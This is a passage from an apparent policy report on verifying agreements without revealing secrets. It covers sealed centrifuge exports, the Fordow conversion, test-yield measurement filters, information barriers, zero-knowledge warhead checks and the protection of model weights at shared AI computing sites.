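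Russia protected itself mainly by selling older technology. Its atomic energy minister at the time, Victor Mikhailov, said that the machines' design was 15 years old and that Russia's own plants would soon have machines 1.5 to 2 times as productive. The two countries also signed an agreement to protect confidential information. The Russians put shrouds over some sensitive equipment but, according to Bukharin, not over the centrifuges. One Russian participant told him that they were doing this at their own peril, but that the money was good.

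The sources disagree about how much the Chinese did themselves. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a later minister, Yevgeny Adamov, told reporters in Beijing that the plant was a turnkey project with no transfer of technology. Zhang, who spoke to experts at the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), writes that Russia supplied the machines and technical help while China built and ran the plants. Bukharin adds that the Russians set up a pilot cascade in 1994 to train Chinese workers. Zhang's account is more believable because it fits the training programme and Adamov had a reason to play down what Russia was giving away. Even so, workers can learn to run a centrifuge plant without learning how to make the rotors.

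Zhang concludes that China's own centrifuges are "likely based on the Russian technology". His best evidence is the order of events. China had worked on centrifuges since 1958 and had a pilot plant by the mid-1980s, but the plant worked so badly that China turned to Russia. Once China had the Russian machines, CNNC began a programme to localise the technology. It produced its own first centrifuge in 2002 and had a demonstration plant running at Lanzhou by 2010.

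Other explanations are possible. Khan claimed to have helped China build a plant near Hanzhong in the early 1980s, though nobody has shown that he contributed much. China had also developed a centrifuge in 1981 from material published abroad, according to Arms Control Wonk's *China's New Centrifuge Plants* (2013), by Jeffrey Lewis. CNNC says its newer machines are its own work and intellectual property, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant* (2018). A manufacturer hoping to export would say this whether or not it had learned from Russia.

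Estimates of how good the Chinese machines are settle less than they seem to. Zhang and Lewis both measured buildings in satellite images and divided each plant's estimated capacity by its floor space. They apparently looked at the same halls, but reached opposite conclusions about who was ahead:

| Plant | Arms Control Wonk | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| First three Russian-supplied sections | 18 to 20 SWU per square metre | 18 to 23 |
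| Chinese machines at Lanzhou | 13, with 500,000 SWU shared between two halls | 27, with 500,000 SWU in each hall |
| Chinese machines at Hanzhong | 14 | 33 for each of two layers |

Much of the difference comes from whether two halls at Lanzhou hold 500,000 SWU or a million. Zhang's figure is probably better, because he wrote later and checked his estimates with Chinese experts. But even a correct figure would show only how much separative work fits into a building. China could have reached that capacity by improving a Russian design, designing its own machine or stacking the machines higher.

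The Russian machines therefore probably helped China, but there is little public evidence that China copied them. A drawing or a dismantled Chinese centrifuge would be much stronger evidence. The closest thing to direct evidence is a case from 2000, when Russia's security service arrested a Chinese citizen who was buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers in the Urals. Bukharin does not say who sent him.

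Russia did lose much of its business with China. Zhang estimates that by 2015 China had about 4.5 million SWU a year of civilian enrichment capacity, only a third of it from Russian machines. China also planned to sell enrichment services abroad.

### Fordow was meant to become a research centre

At Fordow, in Iran, outside powers wanted to change the use of an existing plant. Iran had built it about 80 metres underground and disclosed it to the IAEA only in 2009. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, the JCPOA, Iran had spent too much on the site to give it up, but the Western countries would not accept any enrichment there, because the site was harder to bomb than Iran's main plant at Natanz.

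*The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists* (Khlopkov, 2025) traces the compromise to Zelenogorsk, a Siberian town where a Russian enrichment plant also uses centrifuges to separate stable isotopes, the non-radioactive forms of elements such as zinc and xenon, which are sold for use in medicine and industry. Under the compromise, Iran could keep some centrifuges spinning at Fordow if they did the same work.

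The agreement turned Fordow into a "nuclear, physics and technology centre" open to foreign scientists. It allowed 1,044 centrifuges to stay, in six cascades in one wing. Two cascades would run without uranium and switch to producing stable isotopes, and the other four would stand idle. Iran would put the rest of the site's centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring, and for 15 years it would neither enrich uranium nor keep nuclear material at the site.

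The centrifuges were Iranian IR-1s, a type derived from the designs Khan had sold, and Russian engineers came as guests to convert them. Iran's partners relied on Iran removing the uranium and disconnecting two cascades from the main feed pipe, not on sealed equipment. Iran had done both by January 2016, but it could undo them because its engineers knew the machines better than any visitor.

The Russian fuel company TVEL started work on the conversion in 2017. The United States left the deal in 2018, and on 6 November 2019 Iran decided to resume enrichment at Fordow. TVEL suspended the project a month later, saying that uranium enrichment and isotope production "cannot be carried out in the same room" (Grabar and Marro, 2019, *Russia Suspends Revamp Work at Iran's Fordow Nuclear Plant*). The objection makes sense, because medical isotopes have to be pure. But TVEL also had a commercial reason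 to leave, because the United States had said it would stop waiving its sanctions on the Fordow work from 15 December.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies nuclear programmes, thinks the plan was weak from the start. Its *Conversion of Fordow* argues that Iran converted little beyond the isotope cascades, and that the deal never made clear what the site should become. Khlopkov's account is more favourable, but he says the project needed several years to reach production. A partner that wants a conversion to last should probably insist on something harder to reverse, such as removing the spare cascades entirely, before it lifts sanctions.

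Fordow went back to enriching uranium. In February 2023 the IAEA found an undeclared change to the plant connected with highly enriched uranium, according to NTI. By May 2025 all six IR-1 cascades were operating again, alongside seven cascades of a newer model. Fordow and Natanz together had by then produced 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June.

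### Proposals for a shared enrichment plant with Iran

Shortly before the bombing, the two sides were discussing whether several countries could jointly own Iran's enrichment. In May 2025 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reports. Oman raised a similar idea, and the United States took it up. In the American version, the IAEA and the United States would monitor the plant.

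Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) says the Americans wanted the consortium outside Iran. An Iranian official said a consortium on Iranian soil was acceptable, but on 4 June Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, refused to stop enrichment inside the country.

Outside analysts have written more about sealed machines than negotiators have. The Washington Institute describes three ways to organise a consortium. Members can pay for a share of the uranium and stay away from the plant. They can divide the steps, so that one country converts the ore and another makes the fuel, or one country can host a "black-box" plant that foreigners control, as the United States does in New Mexico.

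After Iran failed to take up a 2005 offer to share a plant in Russia, the Russians opened an international centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, where foreign members get no access to the enrichment technology. Loukianova (2008), in *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*, notes that members were also not supposed to be developing such technology themselves. That condition would exclude Iran unless it closed its own programme.

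The black-box version would work badly in Iran, though it looks better to the Iranians because the plant would be on their territory. Sealing cannot erase what Iranian engineers already know about their own centrifuges. If the consortium brought in better foreign machines, a seal would protect valuable technology, but Iran could seize the machines. The Washington Institute therefore advises the United States to judge any plant in Iran as if Iran might take it over, whoever runs it at first. A commentary in Energy Central makes the same objection to a possible American black-box plant in Saudi Arabia and calls it "theater", because the host can tell the operators to leave at any time.

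Supporters argue that the alternative is worse. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* contends that the military action of June 2025 made a regional consortium the most compelling way forward. A shared plant would at least put foreign staff on site, and their expulsion would be a clear warning. That warning would be of some use if the other members could act faster than Iran could enrich uranium, which depends on how many machines the plant has and how much uranium it stores.

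The talks have since moved from running a plant together to disposing of the uranium. In April 2026 a senior Iranian lawmaker said that Iran had agreed to dilute 450 kg of it through a consortium on Iranian soil with the United States and Saudi Arabia, but that the Americans had backed out (Iran International, *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says*, 2026). In September *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) reported that Iran had offered to dilute the uranium and transfer it to a third party, but Iran's security chief has insisted that it will not leave the country. Any of these plans would require inspectors to find and measure the uranium, and as of June Iran had let the IAEA visit only Bushehr, a power station.

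### What a seal leaves exposed

A seal protects the materials, shapes and fine tolerances inside a machine, which a customer would need years to work out alone. It does much less to stop knowledge from leaking in other ways.

The supplier's staff and contractors know what is inside the machine. Khan worked for a contractor, and the man arrested in the Urals was dealing with enrichment workers. A supplier can limit how much any one person knows, but somebody has to understand the whole machine to improve it.

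A supplier of bearings or special steel may sell the same part to someone else. The order can also reveal the part's size and material, even if the supplier never learns what the part is for.

Maintenance can also reveal a machine's design. Technicians may have to replace a machine in front of the customer's engineers, and a centrifuge that breaks apart at full speed may expose its parts. The supplier can count and weigh every unit it removes to check that nothing is missing. A tamper-evident enclosure, which researchers also propose for AI chips, would show whether anyone had opened a machine, but the customer may already have learned the design by then.

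**Performance data.** The customer must know how much uranium goes in and how much comes out. From these amounts and their enrichment it can calculate the plant's total separative work, then divide by the number of machines:

500,000 SWU ÷ 200,000 machines = 2.5 SWU per machine

Years of records would also show how much electricity each machine uses and how often one fails. They would give an engineer a target that he knows somebody has reached, but would not show him how to make a rotor. Zhang attempted a rougher version of the same calculation from satellite photographs. The supplier could group the machines in closed blocks and report only each block's output, but that would make it harder for the customer to check that it was getting what it had paid for.

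The arrangement also has drawbacks for the supplier. Because the customer cannot repair anything, the supplier has to guarantee the output and send its own technicians for as long as the plant runs. If it sells an older model to limit what the customer could learn, it earns less, and a competing supplier may offer a better one. Even then, the customer's engineers gain experience of running a plant that would help them build their own.

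The customer, in turn, depends on a machine it cannot fix and a supplier it may not trust. In the 1970s Iran lent more than $1 billion to Eurodif, a European enrichment consortium in which it held 10%, but it never received its share of the uranium. France took until 1991 to repay the loan. Iranian officials still cite this when they explain why they want their own centrifuges. If a supplier refuses to deliver, the customer may therefore build its own machines, which the seal was meant to prevent.

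## Measuring an object without revealing its secrets

The customer at a sealed enrichment plant doesn't need to see inside the centrifuges because it only wants the uranium they produce. Arms inspectors have a harder job because what they need to know, such as how powerful a bomb is or whether a container really holds a warhead, depends on physical properties that the owner keeps secret. In 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists tried to measure two live nuclear explosions without exposing the design of the bombs.

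### A dispute about 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests larger than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for sixteen years, but both governments said they were complying. From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that a measurement error led to these accusations. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group that had run its own seismic experiments with Soviet scientists. But much of the paper's argument rests on measurements that others can check.

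Seismic stations around the world record the waves from an underground explosion, and analysts convert the size of the waves into kilotons with a formula based on past explosions of known yield. The American formula came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep under the site absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, carries the waves much better, so the same bomb looks bigger there. The United States had seen this effect in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. American analysts corrected the Soviet readings, but on the advice of a cautious scientific panel they used only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested.

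Officials also described the seismic method as accurate only to within a factor of two. For a true yield of 150 kilotons, this means that 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. Some of the scatter is random, and analysts can reduce it by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If three independent methods are each uncertain by a factor of 2, the combined uncertainty is:

2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5

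The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which needs equipment at the test site. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast it gets shorter. A more powerful bomb drives the shock wave faster. The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Near the limit, however, an error of only one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons.

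At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the methods at each other's test sites. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes this as the first time scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had worked together. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, technicians from both countries had been at the Nevada Test Site since April 1988, preparing for an explosion of 100 to 150 kilotons. The first explosion took place on 17 August. The White House said that day that it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX as a routine method (Reagan Library, 1988). The second explosion took place on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

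The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the distant Soviet seismic reading was 140. American officials insisted the test had been below the limit. They were probably right, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton explosion could produce any reading from about 108 to 182. But the same reasoning applies to the Soviet tests the United States had called likely violations.

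After the Semipalatinsk test, the White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive. Outsiders could not check whether it was effective, because the American government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion even though Moscow had given permission. A 1988 study for Congress had already concluded that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than a well-calibrated seismic network. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that officials liked CORRTEX partly because it works only for tests announced in advance. It therefore could not help police a complete test ban, which the administration did not want. A former Pentagon official confirmed this motive soon after leaving office.

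### How the host kept its bomb design out of the recording

A cable ten metres from a nuclear bomb can pick up both the shock wave and electrical pulses from the first instants of the explosion. Those pulses could help an expert work out how the bomb operates. The 1990 protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) gives the fullest public description of how the partners blocked the pulses. They wrote it after the 1988 joint experiment, so the equipment used then may have differed in detail.

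The protocol covers the whole measurement, from the delivery of the equipment to the copying of the data:

1. The guest sends its equipment ahead with circuit diagrams and instructions. The host may examine every component and has 45 days to approve it or explain its objections.
2. The host drills the second hole with its own machinery, but only the guest's equipment goes into it. The guest receives samples of the surrounding rock, because the speed of the shock wave depends on the rock as well as on the bomb.
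3. The host lowers the bomb in a closed canister. Inspectors may measure the outside of the canister, look over its surface and watch it go down the hole, but they never see inside.
4. The guest's staff fit an "anti-intrusiveness device" to every cable. It interrupts any signal that has nothing to do with measuring the yield.
5. After the explosion, both sides enter the recording station together. The guest makes two identical copies of the data, and the host chooses which one to keep.

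The host supplies the filter, the device in step 4, but only from models that both sides have approved, and it must not interfere with the yield measurement. Once it is in place, neither side may touch it unless the other is watching. When everyone leaves before the explosion, the host gets sole control of the trigger. The electrical pulses reach the cable before the shock wave has crushed much of it, so a short interruption can remove them and still leave enough of the recording to calculate the yield.

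Other rules prevent smaller leaks. The host may keep its own monitoring instruments in a separate building at least 50 metres from the guest's recorders, with optical fibres between them. Before the test, both sides seal the recording station whenever the guest's staff leave it. The host's staff, rather than the guest's, normally take the photographs the guest requests, and the guest can demand another attempt before the object goes underground.

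The United States never had a Soviet or Russian explosion to measure under the protocol. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, and the right to measure explosions began 200 days later, but the last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October 1990.

Even so, the James Martin Center credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada and later became the minister responsible for selling centrifuges to China, thought its main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Such conversations can also pass on tacit knowledge, which filters on cables cannot block.

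### From the detector to the light

The filter on the cable worked because the secret signal and the useful one arrived at different times. The signals from a warhead in a box can't be separated this way. The gamma rays that prove it contains plutonium also carry information about the type of plutonium and the materials around it, and an image that shows a part is present also shows its shape.

Sometimes the partners can avoid the problem by asking an easier question. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their different warhead arrangements gave off. This measurement could separate two known missiles but could not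 prove that a particular container held a genuine warhead. The paper adds that nobody has a comparably reliable test for harmful AI systems.

For that, the partners can use an information barrier, which displays only the conclusion. A typical check would go like this:

1. The host brings the item in a closed container and places it in a shielded chamber. Inspectors check the seal on the container but cannot see what is inside.
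2. Detectors record gamma rays and neutrons from the item.
3. Electronics behind the barrier sort the gamma rays by energy. Each radioactive isotope emits its own set of energies, so the result shows which isotopes are present and in what proportions.
4. A small computer compares the result with limits that both sides have agreed.
5. A green light comes on if the item passes, or a red one if it fails. The inspectors see nothing else.
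6. The machine cuts its own power, which erases the memory. It also does this at once if anyone opens the cabinet.

Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms of plutonium and the host's item contains 3.6. The light turns green, so the inspectors learn that the item contains at least 2 kilograms, but not the exact amount.

The host must make sure that nobody can change the question. If inspectors know that the item holds less than 8 kilograms and can reset the limit, they might ask whether it holds more than 4, then whether it holds more than 2 or 6, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range. After ten questions they would know the mass to within about 8 grams:

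8,000 g ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 8 g

A single light is therefore safe only if the partners fix the limits beforehand and restrict the number of measurements. Random instrument error would slow this particular trick, but the host should not rely on it.

### Attributes and templates

The agreed limits in this example are attributes, general properties that the partners expect any genuine item to have. Common choices are the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and a mixture of isotopes suitable for weapons. The guest doesn't need a sample warhead, and the host can keep each limit well away from the true value. But many other objects could pass. A plain lump of weapons plutonium might satisfy every condition without being part of a bomb. Adding conditions makes a fake harder to build, but the guest also learns more about the real item.

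The alternative is a template, a recorded measurement of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. The barrier checks whether each new item matches the recording. A lump of plutonium would probably fail, because its radiation would not have passed through the same layers of material. The inspectors also don't need to know which features matter, because the barrier compares the whole pattern.

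A template describes a secret weapon, so the host will want to keep it, but the guest will worry that the host could replace it. They can lock it in a container that has seals from both sides and that neither can open alone. The comparison also needs some tolerance, since two warheads of the same model may differ slightly in age or manufacture. The tolerance must be loose enough to pass genuine weapons but tight enough to reject a good imitation.

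The choice between measuring attributes and comparing against a template depends on the purpose of the inspection. Attributes are probably enough to confirm that containers in a store hold weapons plutonium. If a treaty requires the destruction of a particular type of warhead, the guest will want a template, because otherwise the host could hand over surplus plutonium and keep its bombs.

### Who gets the last look at the machine

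Before the host lets an information barrier near a warhead, it needs certification, the assurance that the device will not leak secrets through a hidden memory, a radio signal or a flicker in its indicator light. The guest needs authentication, the assurance that the device's green light is accurate. Each side can get its assurance by examining the device closely, but each fears what the other might do during an examination.

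The conflict is sharpest over who inspects the machine last and what happens to it after use. If the guest builds the machine and the host inspects it for a month before use, the guest cannot be sure that it gets the same machine back. If the guest inspects it last, the host cannot be sure that nobody has added a recorder. Once the machine has measured a warhead, the host will never let it leave, because some trace of the secret data might remain. The guest therefore cannot take apart the one machine whose measurement mattered. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that barriers make inspection systems much more complex and may reduce overall confidence in the treaties that rely on them.

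Designing the machine together helps because both sides then know what every part should do. APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports this argument for joint development, which is strongest when the equipment is simple. Engineers can use old processors with few transistors, leave out inessential parts and publish the software. But a joint design does not prove that a particular machine follows it, and Bucknall and colleagues' warning about a backdoor in a jointly developed tool applies here too.

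Random selection helps the partners check the individual machines. They build several identical copies and bring them to the site. The guest picks one at random for the inspection and others to take home, where its engineers can dismantle them. The host can take some copies for its own tests. Nobody knows in advance how each copy will be used.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the guest picks one to use and four to dismantle. If the host has secretly altered two of the ten, the chance that the guest uses an altered machine and finds nothing wrong with the four it dismantles is about 11%. The chance that at least one of those four has been altered is about 67%. Altering one machine, or three, gives the host a slightly lower chance of success. These odds assume that the guest's engineers would recognise an alteration in a machine they dismantled. Random selection does not protect against a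 flaw that both sides have overlooked in all ten, or one that a chip factory put there.

The test ban protocol uses the same idea in its choice between two copies of the data. The guest cannot safely make the copies differ, because it does not know which one the host will take.

### What the trials achieved

The United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996 so that IAEA inspectors could confirm that plutonium removed from weapons programmes did not go back into them, even while it was still in secret weapon parts. Many IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, so the barrier had to keep secrets from third states as well as from the other rival.

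The engineers chose to check attributes, so a container would pass if it held plutonium, the amount was above an agreed minimum, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, which indicates material suitable for weapons. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors a system that checked six attributes of a real weapon component behind an information barrier. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 with technical concepts and a model legal agreement, but neither government went on to put its weapons plutonium under the arrangement. The six years of work had shown that a barrier could hide the data, but not how a guest could be confident in equipment it might never examine after use.

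Russian scientists at Sarov, the weapons laboratory that designed the first Soviet bomb, continued the work with help from Los Alamos and Livermore. Their prototype measured neutrons and gamma rays, checked the same three attributes and reported the results with coloured lights. They demonstrated it to American visitors in 2009. In its open mode, visitors could see the full readings from an unclassified sample. A closed mode, for classified items, hid the readings. Watching the open mode gives a guest some confidence that the detectors and software work, but it is weaker evidence about the closed mode, because a dishonest host could make the machine behave differently when the readings are hidden.

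Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections. They swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in 2009, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British specialists playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the material in the bomb. The inspectors followed the object through a mock dismantlement, using seals, tags, photographs and radiation measurements, while their hosts covered sensitive equipment and escorted them everywhere. In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, the two countries examined more closely how a real weapons site could admit foreigners.

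Engineers from the two countries also jointly designed an information barrier with simple electronics that both could study. The exercises showed that inspectors without security clearance could keep track of an object they were never allowed to see. But the inspectors had no independent proof that the original object was a warhead, and even friendly partners found it hard to trust equipment that had been in the host's possession. Rivals would have had more reason to cheat and to suspect each other.

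### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier collects secret data and then has to hide it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposed a way to avoid collecting the data at all. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly, the project began when a computer scientist told Glaser about zero-knowledge proofs at a faculty lunch. These proofs come from cryptography and let one person convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

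A game with marbles shows the principle. Alice wants to convince Bob that two closed cups contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She secretly puts enough marbles into each of two buckets that adding the marbles from one cup would bring the bucket's total to 100. Bob then decides which cup she empties into which bucket. If both buckets end up with exactly 100, Bob has good evidence that the cups matched, but he still doesn't know how many marbles each cup held.

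In the warhead version, the host provides a test item and a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. A source sends high-energy neutrons through each item towards an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so an ordinary array would record something like an X-ray picture. The host prevents this by preloading the array with a "negative" of the picture, which has fewer counts where a genuine item will let more neutrons through. With a genuine item, the picture and its negative add up to the same total everywhere, so the inspector sees a blank image.

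Take a single detector behind a spot where a genuine item adds 3,000 counts on average. The host secretly preloads 2,000, so the expected total is 5,000, the figure that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give for the maximum count in their simulations. Neutrons arrive at random, so the total will vary. For counts of this kind the typical variation is the square root of the expected number:

√5,000 ≈ 71

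A genuine item therefore produces about 5,000 counts, give or take 71. If the host has removed or replaced some material and the item adds 10% fewer counts, the total is about 4,700:

2,000 + 2,700 = 4,700

This is 300 below the expected total, more than four times the typical variation. With a genuine item, any one detector would read this low in well under one in ten thousand measurements. A real array has many detectors, so one of them is more likely to read low by chance, but a missing part would usually lower several neighbouring readings together.

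### Why the preload has to vary

If the host preloaded exactly 2,000 counts every time, the total would still average 5,000, but only the counts from the item would be random. The total would therefore vary by about √3,000, or 55. If the item added 1,000 counts to an exact preload of 4,000, the total would vary by about √1,000, or 32. An inspector who saw enough readings could use the variation to estimate how many neutrons had passed through the warhead.

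The host therefore makes the preload random too, with an average of 2,000 and the same kind of variation as a neutron count. The sum of two independent counts of this kind varies in the same way, by an amount that depends only on their combined average. With a combined average of 5,000, the total varies by about 71 whether the item contributed 3,000 counts or 1,000. The host can produce this variation by exposing the detectors to neutrons before the inspection.

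The inspector cannot see the preload, so the host could try to use it to disguise a fake. If the fake adds only 2,700 counts, a preload of 2,300 would bring the total back to 5,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare two arrays and hand them over before the inspector randomly chooses which goes behind the reference item and which behind the test item. The table shows the average totals if the host prepares one honest array and one false one.

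| | Honest array, 2,000 preloaded | False array, 2,300 preloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reference item, adds 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Fake test item, adds 2,700 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The host escapes only if the inspector happens to put the false array behind the fake. In the other arrangement both readings are wrong, one too high and one too low. If the host falsifies both arrays, the reference item always gives the cheating away. Each round therefore catches the host at least half the time, and after five rounds with fresh arrays its chance of escaping is:

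(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

Glaser and Goldston give the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five, which is consistent with this calculation.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) later generalized the idea. They treat the preloaded array as a physical form of commitment, a step in cryptography where one side fixes a choice before the other makes theirs, as if sealing it in an envelope. They also discuss which apparatus each side has to trust, and what happens when several secret-keeping checks follow one another. Two measurements that are each safe alone may reveal something when an inspector combines them.

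### The 2016 experiment

The 2014 proposal rested on computer simulations. Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and a colleague then built a working version, which they described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors contained tiny liquid droplets, suspended in a gel and ready to boil. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet turns into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the detector records the neutron count without electronics.

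The team used arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads. The method could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition, and when the arrangements differed, the image was no longer blank. This is good evidence that preloading works with real detectors, but the experiment did not test a warhead, which emits its own radiation. A determined state would also try a subtler fake than a rearranged set of cubes. The earlier simulations partly address the radiation problem because they counted only neutrons above 10 million electronvolts, and plutonium emits few neutrons that energetic on its own.

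### Objections and replies

A host could hide a circuit in an information barrier that turns the light green whenever it detects a certain signal, such as a small change in the power supply. Inspectors could test the machine hundreds of times without triggering the circuit. Philippe and Glaser (2014) see this as a reason to use detectors without electronics, since a tube of gel has no software to alter. The inspector can also examine these detectors after a successful measurement, because they contain only the meaningless total. But the neutron source still has electronics, and if the host could secretly turn it up while it was pointing at a fake, the fake might pass. The inspector should therefore bring or choose the source and monitor its output throughout.

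A fake made from the wrong uranium might also produce almost the same image, because the two main isotopes of uranium stop high-energy neutrons about equally well. Inspectors could add a second measurement with slower neutrons, which split uranium-235 but hardly ever split uranium-238. The host would have to preload that measurement too, which would lengthen the inspection and add equipment that the two sides could dispute.

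Repeated measurements endanger the host's secrets because averaging removes the random variation that hides small differences. After 100 measurements of the same kind, the uncertainty in the average falls from 71 counts to about 7. If two genuine warheads differ by 1% at some point, or the host has placed one of them slightly out of line, the average total there might be off by 30 counts, and the inspector would notice. The pattern of these discrepancies could reveal the edges of a component. The host can protect itself by aligning the items carefully and limiting the number of rounds, but the inspector needs several rounds to catch a false preload, so the partners have to agree on the number before they start.

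A failed inspection is even riskier for the host. If the item does not match, the image is no longer blank, and the inspector can learn something about both objects from the differences. A cheating host has no right to complain, but an honest host that has made a mistake in the preload might reveal part of a real design, so it will want to rehearse in private with its own inspectors.

The hardest objection is that the method proves only that an object matches the reference item, so two identical fakes would also pass. In a review of the 2014 proposal, Sandia National Laboratories (2015) pointed out that inspectors would have to keep track of the reference item between inspections, which adds considerably to the difficulty. They would need seals, cameras or guards to show that nobody had swapped it. The reviewers thought, however, that choosing the preloads and equipment at the last minute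 could be valuable in any inspection system, and that the bubble detectors could be useful for ordinary templates. Sandia staff acted out the procedure in a tabletop exercise in September 2014 to explore its merits for future treaties.

Inspectors could get a trustworthy reference by choosing a warhead at random from a missile on active duty, then sealing it and keeping it under joint watch. A state that wanted to pass off fakes would have to put them on many of its missiles, which would weaken its defences. This is the most convincing reply, but it requires the host to admit inspectors to operational bases, and it doesn't work for old warhead types that exist only in storage. For those, inspectors would have to rely on records and the history of the container.

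### No treaty uses these methods on warheads

No treaty in force uses an information barrier or a zero-knowledge check to confirm that a warhead is genuine. Past agreements between the United States and Russia mostly avoided the need for such checks by limiting missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, which inspectors could count without looking inside. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty provides for a filtered measurement, but only of underground explosions.

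The lack of a treaty has also slowed the research. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes the challenge as building a practical system that detects the violations that matter and rules out even the possibility of snooping. APS reports relatively little progress since 2014, and relatively little need for it. Goldston likened the situation to the army's "hurry up and wait" in reverse. If negotiators ever agree to limit individual warheads, they will want a working system quickly, but the joint design, testing and dismantling of equipment that would give both sides confidence in it could take years.

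## Running a shared AI computing site without exposing models

A trained AI model is a file that can be sent out of a shared site through a cable, and a description of the method behind it may fit on a few pages. In a warhead inspection, the host worries instead about what the inspectors' instruments record, because the warhead itself can't be taken that way. Partners at an AI site have to control what leaves through cables, in pockets and in people's memories, while still giving each other enough evidence to believe the results.

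Here the host runs the computers or owns the model, and the guest tests the model or checks how the host uses the computers. Computer scientists call the host the prover and the guest the verifier.

### What a data centre could reveal

A shared data centre could expose five kinds of secret:

- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training.
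- Training data may include private records or government documents as well as public text.
- Algorithmic insights are ideas that make AI training or operation more effective, and they are often short enough to remember.
- Chip designs include how the chips connect to each other and where they are vulnerable.
- The purpose of the work can be a secret too. A guest who learns that the host is testing a model on missile guidance has learned something about its plans, even without seeing a result.

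AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* warns that a capable spy agency could learn about the design of the models inside a facility by studying its power use and electromagnetic emissions, without accessing any files.

The guest rarely needs to see these secrets in person. In many joint tasks, only a machine has to read them.

| Joint task | Weights | Training data | Algorithmic insights | Chip designs | Purpose |
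|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test one side's finished model | Only the testing machine reads them | Not needed, unless the rule concerns data | Not needed | Enough to trust the testing machine | The guest knows what it is testing |
| Confirm that a cluster did only the declared work | Only the checking machine reads samples | Only the checking machine reads samples | The code goes to the checking machine | Speed and power use | The general type of work |
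| Develop a safety method | The partners can use a public model | They can use public data | Both see the new method | Not needed | Both know it |
| Train a model together | Both have a claim to them | Both need to know what went in | Both see most of the method | Enough to run the chips | Both know it |

Joint training exposes more than any other shared task, as joint design does at any shared site. For the other tasks, the host can let guests use a model without letting them read the file that contains its weights. AI Frontiers quotes Sella Nevo, who led a study of model security at the American research institute RAND, as saying that most work in an AI laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights.

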